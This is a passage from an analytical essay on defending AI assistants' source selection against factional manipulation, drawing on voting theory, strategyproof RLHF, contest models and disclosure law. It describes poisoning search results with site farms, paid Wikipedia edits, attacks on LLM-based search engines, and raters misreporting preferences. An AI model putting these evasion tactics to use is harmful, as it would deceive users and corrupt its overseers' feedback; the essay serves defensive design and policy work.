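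Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in online polls, where one person can vote under several names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) assumed that extra names are free and considered neutral rules, which treat all options alike. He identified all the neutral rules under which nobody ever gains by voting more than once or by staying away. With two options, the rule of this kind that responds most to the votes chooses an option if every vote supports it, and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

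Suppose both options already have some votes. If another vote for option A improved A's chances, a supporter of A could cast it under a false name. The rule can prevent this only if extra votes make no difference. A tie has to give each option an even chance, so every other divided result must too, even 100 votes to one.

If an assistant followed this rule, a faction would have no reason to publish a second page, because more pages wouldn't change the assistant's answers. But the rule also ignores nearly everything else about the sources, so a lone crank would get half of the answers on a question where every other source disagreed.

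The prospects improve if false names cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person vote once for free and pay c for each additional vote, where c is a fraction of what that person gains if the preferred option wins. When both options have votes and A has at least as many as B, the most responsive safe rule chooses A with probability

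P = 1/2 + c·(votes for A − votes for B)

up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15 and A leads by four votes to two, A wins 80% of the time. An extra vote raises A's chances by at most what it costs, so nobody profits from casting one. With c at 0.1, a lead of five votes settles the matter. In a large electorate the lead is nearly always bigger than that, so the chance that the rule picks the option that most voters really prefer approaches 100%.

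How much this helps depends on c. At the lower estimate of the stake in a House race, $75,000, and a price of $10 for a new website, c is about 0.00013. A side with 37 sites against one would then win only 50.5% of the answers, so the safe rule would be little better than choosing at random. A side would need a lead of 3,750 sites to be sure of winning. If a convincing, independent-looking site cost $7,500, c would be 0.1 and a lead of five would be enough.

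A faction can also divide the cost among its members. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. Under the formula above, if A's two supporters each cast one more vote, A's chances rise from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. To prevent this, the rule has to respond less to each vote as the group of supporters grows. Wagman and Conitzer proved that, even in very large electorates, the best rule that is safe against groups picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time if c is 0.1 and each option has the support of at least a third of the voters. If c is 0.01, it does so at least 49% of the time.

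This is a worst case because it assumes that members can commit to sharing the cost of the extra sites. Many coalitions can't, because their members free-ride. But a faction with one rich member doesn't need to share the cost, because that member can pay for the sites alone.

Both results also treat each source as nothing more than a vote. But a page contains reasons and evidence that an assistant can check, so a lab does not have to rely on counting sources. The results limit how much an assistant can safely infer from the number of sites that agree.

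### Making extra identities expensive

A lab can raise c by capping how many pages it takes from one owner. The operator of a site farm then has to make each site appear to have a different owner, which takes more than a new domain name. A careful operator would also vary the sites' designs and, unlike the operator of the 37 sites, spread the registrations over months.

Each extra site also tends to cost less once the operator has a template. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extended their rule to this case. As long as the outcome is uncertain, A's chance is 1/2 plus the total cost of A's identities minus the total cost of B's. If the second site costs $3,000 to design, each later one costs $10, and the stake is $75,000, then 37 sites against one would justify giving A about 54% of the answers. Nearly all of that advantage comes from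 the second site, so the other 35 should get almost no weight.

Per-owner caps work badly on platforms where one company hosts many authors. A lab that treats Reddit as one owner discards thousands of independent opinions, but treating each account as a separate owner encourages people to create fake ones. Wen and colleagues describe consulting firms that already distribute optimised posts across the high-authority platforms that assistants often cite. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) reports that answers about American politics draw a high percentage of their citations from outside sources where content is easy to insert.

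A lab may also be reluctant to apply a cap to its own company. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu-owned domains, almost 14 times the share that other assistants gave those domains. Doubao, from ByteDance, took 25.9% from its parent's domains. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* does not establish why, and easier access to a parent's data may be part of the reason. But a rule limiting each owner to a fifth of all citations would affect both assistants.

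Requiring domains to be at least a few months old would have kept out the 37 sites, but it would also keep out the genuine site of a candidate who entered a race late. A faction that plans ahead can register domains a year early or buy old ones, so an age limit mainly stops improvised influence campaigns.

Reputation is harder to fake because a site earns it over years. But filtering by reputation may remove one side's sources more often than the other's. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined the Icelandic news outlets that an AI information service cited. Only two had audiences that leaned nationalist, and experts had flagged both as doubtful sources. The public also rated the heavily flagged outlets as less independent of political interests, so the experts may well have been right. Still, excluding flagged outlets would have left the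 service with none whose audience leaned nationalist.

Open search did not guarantee reputable sources either. In 287 answers based on web search, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. A lab that wants such outlets included may have to add them itself. The paper describes choosing between a curated collection and the open web as a trade-off between trust and coverage, which matters most for questions that few reputable outlets have addressed.

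### Means and medians

For questions with a numerical answer, a lab has to decide how to combine estimates that disagree. Suppose five sources report that a rent cap reduced building by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 6%. If the last source exaggerates and reports 40%, the mean rises to 12.4% but the median stays at 6%.

The median does not protect against false identities. If the exaggerator publishes its 40% figure on four more sites, it has five of the nine estimates, and the median jumps to 40%. On a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority answer, so it amplifies a lead in spending just as majority rule does. A lab that uses medians still needs to limit each owner's influence.

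Exaggeration is also a problem when people rate a model's replies during training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want the finished model to suit their own preferences and may misreport those preferences to get it. Each rater compares pairs of replies. From these comparisons, the training method infers how much weight the rater gives to various features of a reply, and it tries to produce the model that satisfies the raters best on average. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

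In an adapted version of one of their examples, two raters judge replies about rent caps. Rater 1 cares only about the case for caps, and rater 2 only about the case against. Reply A scores 0.5 on each case. Reply B scores 0.75 on the case for caps and 0 on the case against. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike any mention of the case against, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Rater 1's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

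Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one dishonest rater can make a recent averaging method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But with k raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can do k times worse than the best possible model, so ten raters might get a tenth of the benefit. This follows from a classic theorem on voting, under which a fully strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

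Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights separately, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. The amount a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

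The price is a loss in performance, which has an upper limit of roughly

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

leaving out constants and the question of how well the comparisons cover the possible replies. The second part disappears with enough comparisons, though the number needed rises quickly with the number of raters. The first part shrinks only if the lab recruits more raters. It arises because the median ignores how strongly people feel. If three raters give a feature no weight and two give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the minority's concern disappears. That is a serious cost on a question of values.

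The guarantee also requires that a model can adjust each feature independently. A short reply may not allow this, since more space for one side's case leaves less for the other's. The method also assumes that the lab knows who its raters are. If a faction got enough of its supporters hired to make up most of the raters, it would control the median.

### Ranking for variety

A lab can also seek variety when it ranks pages, which might counter the loss of topical diversity that competition for rank tends to cause. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when publishers adapt to such a ranking. Users who type the same query may care about different aspects of it, and each publisher chooses which aspects to cover. The outcome is *stable* if it is a Nash equilibrium and *diverse* if the pages differ from one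 another.

The paper studies two established methods that fill the list one place at a time. Both favour relevant pages, but xQuAD also favours pages on aspects that the chosen pages don't cover well, while xMMR also favours pages unlike those already chosen. The paper then adjusts each method so that it always picks the page that adds the most value for the user, given the pages above it.

| Method | Users' interests | Publishers | Stable outcome | Different pages |
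|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | No |
| xQuAD | Asymmetric | Three or more | Not guaranteed | – |
| xMMR | Any | Two | Yes | Yes |
| xMMR | Any | Three or more | Not guaranteed | Yes, if an outcome is stable |
| Adjusted xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | No |
| Adjusted xQuAD | Asymmetric, two aspects | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusted xMMR | Any | Any number | Yes | Yes |

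Interests are symmetric when, for example, half of users want the case for rent caps and half want the case against. xQuAD is meant to encourage coverage, but with symmetric interests it leads every publisher to write the same page, halfway between the two cases. If three quarters of users want one case and a quarter want the other, three publishers may keep rewriting their pages forever. The adjusted version of xMMR is the only method in the table that always allows a stable and diverse outcome.

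This version could also help against false identities, even if the lab doesn't know who owns each site. A page adds nothing new if it covers the same aspects to the same degree as a page ranked above it. So 37 sites making the same argument would gain little from their number, even if an AI system had worded each one differently.

But diversity here means only that the pages are not identical, so two pages that both favour rent caps can count as diverse. Like the publisher game, the model also assumes that publishers earn exactly what their pages are worth to users, which is often untrue of factions. Rewarding novelty could also help a fringe claim, which differs from other claims because no competent person believes it. A lab would therefore need to check accuracy before ranking for variety.

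### Wikipedia as a prize

The more a lab relies on reputable sources, the more a faction gains by influencing one of them. Wikipedia is the most obvious target. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), it accounted for 5,800 of 131,514 citations, about twice as many as YouTube, which came second.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, accused Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, of arranging paid Wikipedia edits for clients including Qatar. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation found that the firm offered some clients an outsourced team of Wikipedia editors, and that some of the work was meant to improve Qatar's image before the 2022 World Cup. Portland denies the allegations. Most of the edits were made before people relied on AI assistants, but such edits now also reach people through assistants'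 answers. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), said that small edits "punch above their weight" because readers hardly notice them.

Other attempts to change Wikipedia have been open. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that the site's influence on chatbots has motivated its critics. In November 2025 its co-founder Jimmy Wales objected to the article "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. He proposed saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either used or rejected that description. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, told him to argue his case like anyone else. The two versions follow different rules for combining sources, since Wales's reported the disagreement and the existing one stated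 a conclusion.

Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, tried to recruit his followers to help change Wikipedia's rules on how it represents viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. Wikipedia banned him in 2026. Britta Gustafson, a long-standing editor, argued in Techdirt that his approach had broken rules meant to keep discussions fair. Wikipedia settles disputes more by argument and the quality of sources than by the number of people on each side, which limits what a faction gains by bringing in supporters or creating fake accounts.

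That defence depends on enough editors paying attention. Gustafson considers many of the most popular articles on politics thorough, but says that second-tier articles do not consistently get the same scrutiny. A faction would therefore do better to edit the article on a minor official than the one on abortion. Banning an editor does not undo their edits, and ADL's *Damage Done*, from October 2026, says that even banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, is a party to the dispute over how Wikipedia covers Israel, but its point about old edits would apply to any faction's work.

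An owner cap limits the harm from a captured article to one page in nine, as long as the other eight do not copy from it. A lab could also use a version of an article that has not changed for some days, but it would then be late with news.

### Scoring the three policies

The table shows how the policies differ in spending sensitivity and evidence sensitivity. It starts from an even split with r at 1 and gives faction 1's share after its spending doubles or its evidence doubles in strength. Under the table's assumptions, the extra money buys more sites under the same ownership, while stronger evidence makes independent publishers more likely to take faction 1's side. The first figure in each cell applies if the answer reports how the pages divide, and the second applies if the answer follows the majority.

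| Policy | After spending doubles | After evidence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 67% / 67% | 67% / 67% |
| Nine pages | 67% / 86% | 67% / 86% |
| Nine pages, one per owner, if the lab detects all the extra sites | 50% / 50% | 67% / 86% |
| Nine pages, one per owner, if the lab detects half of them | 60% / 73% | 67% / 86% |
| Nine pages, with three guaranteed to each side | 56% / 74% | 56% / 74% |

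Reading more pages never improves one measure without worsening the other. Capping each owner is the only policy here that separates money from evidence, but only as far as the lab can identify owners. A cap also would not stop a faction from spending its money on better pages or on recruiting real allies.

Guaranteeing pages to each side reduces both sensitivities. That suits questions of values, but on a factual question it reserves three pages for a side that may have no good evidence. The guarantee works much less well under a majority rule, because the guaranteed pages cancel out and the three remaining pages decide the answer.

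Guaranteeing each side places among the sources also gives factions something new to compete for. Members of one side may fight over which page represents them, and a faction could use false identities to fill its opponent's places with weak arguments. For election questions, a lab could reduce that risk by taking each party's position from the party's own site. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* found that assistants used a smaller proportion of these primary sources for questions about the ruling party than for questions about the opposition. The user's ideology did not consistently affect which sources the assistants chose, so a lab could test for this imbalance without simulating many kinds of user.

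On factual questions, following the majority is attractive if the lab is confident that it can identify site owners, because the side with strong evidence then gets 86% of the answers instead of 67%. But if half of the extra sites escape detection, a faction that doubles its spending gains 23 percentage points under the majority rule, compared with 10 if the assistant reports how its sources divide. A lab that doubts it can spot false identities therefore has good reason to report the division.

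## Disclosure and the removal of covert advocacy

Limiting each owner's share of an assistant's sources works only if the lab knows who the owners are. Publishers could name their sponsors, and a lab could remove sites whose operators hide their identities. Economists also argue for openness more generally, because rival interests can bring out the truth between them.

### When rivals bring out the truth

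In a *persuasion game*, interested parties can prove facts or keep quiet about them, but they cannot forge proof. Suppose a tenants' association knows how much a rent cap reduced housing construction. The figure could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the association wants readers to think it is low. If it publishes nothing, a sceptical reader assumes the figure is 10%. The association therefore gains by publishing any figure below 10%. It stays silent only if the figure is 10%, so readers can infer the figure from its silence.

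A more trusting reader can still learn the truth if the tenants' association has a rival. Suppose the reader assumes the figure is 5% unless someone proves otherwise, and a landlords' association has the same data. The landlords will publish the figure if it is above 5%, and the tenants will publish it if it is below.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that competition may be unnecessary for full disclosure if the reader is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' interests. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, though strongly opposed interests can make up for some of what the reader lacks. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate that full disclosure requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is.

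The argument fits factions on a divisive question less well than their opposed interests suggest, because they cannot prove many of their claims. Nobody can prove in advance what a candidate's housing plan will cost, or prove at all that a rent cap is fair. An assistant that doesn't check a page's statistics also cannot tell proof from invented figures.

Hidden sponsors cause a different problem, because readers can count a party's omissions against it only if they know who the party is. The Kalamazoo Beacon looked like a newspaper, so ChatGPT had little reason to check for omissions in its coverage of Sean McCann.

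One faction may also have more money than the other. Suppose the figure on rent caps comes from a study that only the landlords can afford. They publish it if it is above 5% and withhold it otherwise. If every figure from 0 to 10% is equally likely, the trusting reader ends up believing 6.25% on average, although the true average is 5%. A reader who knew that the landlords had paid for a study would infer from their silence that the figure was low. Naming sponsors can therefore partly make up for unequal budgets, but only if the reader uses that information.

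### Sponsors who identify themselves

A sponsor can identify itself to the assistant, the assistant can pass that information on to the user, and the lab can tell the public how it chooses sources and writes answers. American law already covers part of the first step. Clock Tower X registered its work for Israel under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which also requires agents of foreign governments and other foreign principals to label their material conspicuously, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The act defines political activities to include any attempt to influence "any section of the public within the United States" on policy, which is broad enough to cover web pages written for chatbots.

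An assistant may never read a page's disclosure label. Clock Tower X's *Disarming Hamas Is the Only Path to Lasting Peace* (2026), an article on one of the firm's sites, has its label after the copyright notice, so a system that reduces pages to a few relevant passages could easily drop it.

The official forms are little help to a lab. Clock Tower X wrote "Monthly fee for services" in the section of the June 2026 form meant for a full description of the nature and method of the work. The Jerusalem Post reports that Piro, the agency behind the Hanover Institute, registered the same month and listed websites among its means of distribution, but left the specific sites to be determined. Copies of the published material are more useful. The Department of Justice's public index lists new batches from Clock Tower X on 7, 9 and 13 June. A lab could extract site names from such filings and treat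 all the sites as having one owner.

In January 2025 the Justice Department proposed new rules for labels. According to fara.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*, opinion articles would carry the label in the byline or author's biography, and websites would carry it on their "home" and "about" pages. An assistant that retrieves only the article would probably receive a label in the byline, but would not receive one on the home page. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August the department was considering a final rule with many of these proposals but had set no date.

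The act does not cover purely domestic campaigns. Federal election rules require notices on political committees' public websites and on some paid political messages on other people's sites, but they largely exempt what individuals publish on their own sites. Whether the 37-site network needed notices therefore depends on who ran it, which nobody has established. Since October 2025, the European Union has required political advertising to carry a label naming the sponsor, and its definition of advertising could include paid articles aimed at chatbots.

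American broadcasters must make reasonable efforts to learn who sponsors an advertisement, and must announce a foreign government's sponsorship if they know of it, according to *FCC Further Delays But Only In Part Broadcasters Obligations*. AI labs could be held to a similar rule, which would require them to tell users when an assistant relies on a page with a foreign-agent label. Labs could not reasonably investigate every site, though, because they have no contract with most of the publishers whose pages their assistants use.

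Covert operators can also supply false information about themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that the Kalamazoo Beacon's source code labelled its stories as "news articles". A lab that trusted such labels would have treated the site as more credible because of the false label.

### Labels inside the answer

Wen and colleagues want disclosure in the answer itself, so that users don't have to open a link to find it. In a 2026 position paper, they ask labs to add a clear marker when a commercial connection affects the evidence an answer cites or the way it presents a subject. The marker would appear only if the model used a sponsored page. To avoid mistakes, labs would rely on unambiguous signals, such as the code that websites use to mark sponsored links. They also ask policymakers to extend the rules on undisclosed advertising to these answers.

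The proposal concerns commerce, but labs could apply it to politics by using foreign-agent statements and campaign notices as signals. An answer might then include a note that two of its five sources come from a firm working for Israel. Some assistants already name the sources of claims in the text of their answers, as Claude did with Russian state media in GDI's test.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that no label is fully reliable, since a broader detector catches more hidden sponsors but also marks more innocent pages. A label can also reduce trust in a true claim. They reply that labs should label only clear cases and add a brief note that sponsorship does not make a claim wrong. Labelling only clear cases protects honest publishers from false accusations, but the clearest cases are sponsors who have already identified themselves. Users might also assume that an unlabelled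 page has no sponsor. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that those who hide their motives can outperform those who advertise openly.

Even accurate labels may not help readers much. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment with 147 students and jars of coins. Some students served as advisers and examined each jar closely. The others estimated its value after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, while others earned more when the estimates were too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers benefited from high estimates learned about the conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

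| What paid the adviser more | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and the estimators who knew of the conflict made larger errors than those who didn't. The informed estimators' average estimate almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but partly by luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average back up. Their individual estimates became more scattered.

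Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure to compensate for readers discounting their advice, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The same pattern appeared when 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time, estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but they had more exaggeration to correct.

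Warnings can fail even when the adviser doesn't respond to them. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also learned that the person who supplied the figure wanted a high or a low answer. The warnings had no significant effect on how far the suggestions shifted the students' answers.

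Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious to readers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, because a reputation for honesty is then valuable. Factions with permanent names have some reason to protect their reputations, but an operator who can abandon a website after an election has very little reason to do so.

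These results probably apply only in part to factions. An adviser in a laboratory experiment may feel guilty about misleading a stranger, but a campaign consultant probably does not, so a label would remove little restraint. The consultant would still have an incentive to exaggerate if users discount labeled claims. With two factions, both may exaggerate, and an assistant can compare their claims. An AI lab can also discount sponsored pages by a fixed amount before the model writes its answer, so users do not have to guess how much to disbelieve. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the wording and placement of labels, and measuring whether users understand them and look for other sources.

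### Publishing the lab's own rules

Users and factions may also want to know how the lab chooses sources. Wen and colleagues ask regulators to require high-level descriptions of which sources are eligible, how the system filters them and how it selects citations. A campaign could use such a description to object to a rule that favours incumbents, instead of complaining about one bad answer.

Publishing the rules also helps people who want to exploit them. If a lab revealed that its assistant strongly prefers recent dates, publishers would change the dates on their pages without improving the content. Publishing an exact cut-off could make the contest more like an all-pay auction, because a faction would know how large a lead it needed.

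Secrecy, however, favours factions that can afford to experiment. Wen and colleagues estimate that 10,000 automated queries cost between $50 and $325, so a consultant can cheaply look for patterns in an assistant's choices, though interpreting them takes skill. A county candidate with one website is less likely to hire a consultant. The low price also lets outside researchers check a lab's claims. Wen and colleagues suggest asking a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and recording how the citations change.

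Some rules are safe to publish because the easiest way to satisfy them is to do what the lab wants. A publisher that learns that hidden sponsorship leads to removal, for example, can comply by naming its sponsor. Publishing ranking signals is riskier, because a publisher that learns that the assistant favours pages with many statistics can invent some. A lab could therefore publish its rules on ownership, sponsorship and appeals in full, but only outline its ranking signals. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) cites earlier work in which transparency about an algorithm increased a firm's profits but did not always benefit its users, so even a lab that gains from openness has to check whether its users do.

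### Why disclosure needs enforcement

Suppose a lab gives openly sponsored pages half the weight of other pages. Two factions spend equal amounts, and r is 1. If both name themselves, the discounts cancel out and each gets half of the answers. If only one hides, its pages count in full and it gets 67% of the answers. Each therefore has a reason to hide unless the lab looks for hidden sponsors. If the lab removes all of a faction's pages whenever it catches the faction hiding, a faction whose rival is open does better on average by naming itself too, once the lab catches more than one in four hidden sponsors.

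Labs already remove or demote some sites, as Google apparently did with part of the 37-site network and OpenAI may have done with the Ballot Brief. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and works to make such cases less common.

Hu models what happens when rivals can manipulate an assistant repeatedly. Two publishers compete for a market worth 1 in each round. If neither attacks, each gets 0.5. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a publisher whose attack succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the publishers share a market that has shrunk to β, a number below 1, because the assistant's answers have become worse. On average, the payoffs are:

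- Neither attacks: R = 1/2 each.
- Only one attacks: the attacker gets T = (1 + p)/2 − c, and the other gets S = (1 − p)/2.
- Both attack: Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)·p²/2 − c each.

When c is low enough, each round is a prisoner's dilemma. The rounds continue indefinitely, and each publisher values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that each holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Restraint lasts if

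δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)·p²)

Publishers who care more about the future, or who face higher costs, are more likely to hold back. The effect of p is surprising. Suppose that β is 0.4, δ is 0.6 and a more effective attack costs more, with c = 0.1p. Holding back forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. Attacking is worth T in the first round and Q in every later round, for a total of T + δQ/(1 − δ).

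| Chance that an attack succeeds (p) | First round (T) | Each later round (Q) | Total from attacking | Total from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.28 | 1.25 |

When attacks succeed 80% of the time, a publisher that starts a fight loses more later than it gains at first. If a lab cuts the success rate to 20%, the immediate gain shrinks, but the fight also does much less damage and attacks take fewer resources, so attacking becomes the better choice.

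Publishers may also be able to choose a weaker attack than the strongest available. With these numbers, the most profitable success rate is about 0.28. A defence that lowers the maximum success rate from 0.8 to 0.4 leaves that option open, so the incentive to attack is unchanged. Hu calls this a futile defence region.

This does not justify weakening defences. The gain from attacking at 20% is only 0.03, and restraint at 80% depends on a threat of endless retaliation. Hu also examines tit-for-tat, in which a publisher answers one attack with one attack. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p. With costs of 0.1p, the threshold is 0.8 at every success rate. Publishers with a δ of 0.6 would therefore attack anyway, and a lower success rate would protect users.

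Penalties for attempted manipulation address the problem more directly. At a success rate of 20%, raising the cost of each attack from 0.02 to about 0.033 is enough to restore restraint. A lab could add that much by giving attackers a 2.6% chance per round of a penalty equal to a publisher's ordinary market share. The penalty has to apply to failed attacks too. Hu also finds that a one-time cost deters less than a recurring one, so ongoing checks work better than a single registration fee.

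When publishers are unequal, restraint depends on the one more tempted to attack, such as one whose attacks are cheaper or more effective. A faction with a skilled consultant could therefore start a fight that its rival would have avoided. Elections also make restraint harder, because neither side has to fear retaliation after the last day. Hu also assumes that each publisher can see what the other did, but factions use false identities to prevent this. If a lab found the operators and named them publicly, the threat of retaliation in Hu's model would be more realistic.

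### Exclusion lists and fights over them

A lab can remove sites one at a time or use a list. GDI suggests keeping an up-to-date list of sites linked to known malicious state actors. It also accepts that an assistant may cite a hostile state's site if it clearly identifies the source and puts the claims in context. This exception is sensible because an answer about Russia's negotiating position may need to quote the Russian government.

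New sites are added to domain lists late, and an operator can replace a listed domain for about $10. The lists also miss copies of the material on other sites, which made up most of the state-controlled news that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese training text.

Even an accurate test for covert sites can wrongly list many legitimate ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 political sites are covert. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would list 180 covert sites and 98 legitimate ones, so about a third of the entries would be mistakes. If most of those mistakes affect one side, the list moves answers towards the other, even if nobody intended it.

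Factions also have a strong reason to get their rivals listed. At r = 1, removing half of a rival's equally effective pages raises a faction's share from 50% to 67%. Doubling its own spending would produce the same gain, but a complaint usually costs far less. A faction could even build obviously fake sites supporting its opponent and report them, hoping the lab would also punish the opponent's real sites.

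GDI has already been part of such a fight. In 2022 it named ten American news sites as the riskiest for disinformation, including the New York Post and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Critics saw the list as politically biased. In 2023 two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, joined Texas in suing the State Department over its support for GDI and NewsGuard. A list of state actors is easier to defend than a general rating of news quality, but someone still has to decide whether a site follows a government's orders or merely agrees with it.

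Official registers of foreign agents are also subject to politics. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, the Trump administration threatened in September 2026 to hold critics of AI and data centres criminally liable if it considered their work to further foreign propaganda. If a lab automatically excluded anyone the government called a foreign agent, officials could use that label to remove their critics from its assistant's answers. Labelling registered agents instead of excluding them would do less harm if the government misused the register.

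A lab can reduce these fights by listing sites for conduct it can document, such as falsely claiming to be independent, rather than for their views. It should tell the site's operator why it acted and allow an appeal. Appeals matter most shortly before an election, when a mistake that takes three weeks to correct may last for the rest of the campaign. Demoting a doubtful site while the lab investigates would harm an innocent publisher less than removing it.

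### Scoring disclosure and removal

The table starts from the same even split as before, with r at 1, and assumes that answers report how their sources divide. Faction 1 spends its extra money on sponsored pages, and stronger evidence brings it more support from independent publishers.

| Policy | After spending doubles | After evidence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure or removal | 67% | 67% |
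| Labels for users, with no change to the answer | 67% | 67% |
| Half weight for sponsored pages, if every sponsor is open | 60% | 67% |
| Half weight for sponsored pages, if half hide their sponsors | 64% | 67% |
| Removal of half of the extra pages, if all are covert | 60% | 67% |
| The same removal, plus a tenth of faction 1's independent pages by mistake | 58% | 64% |

Labels shown to users don't change how sensitive the assistant's answer is to spending or to evidence, though they may affect what readers believe. Sponsor disclosure makes the answer less sensitive to spending only if the lab uses the information to weight its sources. This weighting doesn't make the answer less sensitive to evidence as long as the lab doesn't change the weight of independent pages, but a well-supported argument may sometimes reach the assistant only because a sponsor paid for the research. The lab could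 avoid discounting that evidence by giving full weight to claims it can check elsewhere.

Removal can reduce spending sensitivity further if the lab finds more of the covert pages. But the mistakes in the last row would leave faction 1 with only 47% of the answers before either side changed anything. A lab should therefore remove pages only when it has good evidence of deception, and use labels or lower weights when it only suspects a hidden sponsor. The table has no row for publishing the rules because the effect depends on which rule is published. Publishing an ownership rule can make covert spending less useful, while publishing an exact ranking formula can make each dollar more effective.

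## Refusal and balanced answers

A lab has to find out who is behind a page before it can remove covert sites or discount sponsored pages. When it cannot, it can still limit the factions' influence on the assistant's answers by presenting both sides regardless of how much each has published, or by declining to answer.

### A fixed weight for each side

A *balance floor*, written h, is a fixed weight that a lab gives each side of a question, whatever either side spends. With r at 1, Tullock's formula becomes

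p1 = (x1 + h) / (x1 + x2 + 2h)

If faction 1 spends 40, faction 2 spends 10 and h is 25, faction 1 gets 65% of the answers instead of 80%. A lab might create such a floor by training its model to combine a standard account of each side's case with whatever the assistant retrieves.

Refusal can lead to the same formula. Suppose an assistant refuses less often when it finds more material, with probability 2h / (x1 + x2 + 2h), and otherwise favours each faction in proportion to its spending. In the example, it favours faction 1 in 40% of its replies, favours faction 2 in 10%, and refuses in 50%. If a refusal is worth half the prize to each side, faction 1 gets 40% plus half of 50%, which is 65% again.

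Economists call a fixed weight like h a *head start*, and a contest that ends without a winner a *draw*. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, credits Amegashie (2006) with an early version in which every contestant has the same head start, and shows how head starts and draws are related. A contest with head starts can work in two stages. In the first, either a contestant wins through effort or nobody wins. If nobody wins, the second stage, which for an assistant is the refusal, divides the prize according to the head starts.

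*A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019) uses Nti's earlier formula for draws, which adds a fixed amount to the denominator. In the paper's model, the loser pays the winner and neither pays after a draw, so a draw is halfway between winning and losing. Setting the fixed amount to 2h therefore gives the refusal case. A lab could also refuse only when neither side's material is good enough. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) adds a minimum standard of performance to Tullock's contest, and the resulting formula also describes a contest with ties.

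Head starts have weaker theoretical support than Tullock's basic formula. Yu derives them from a few general principles, but the proof needs at least three contestants. Yu also cites Kirkegaard's criticism that contests with head starts, unlike the basic formula, mostly lack a derivation from noisy performance. The balance floor is therefore only an assumption when there are two factions, though a reasonable one.

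### How large a floor has to be

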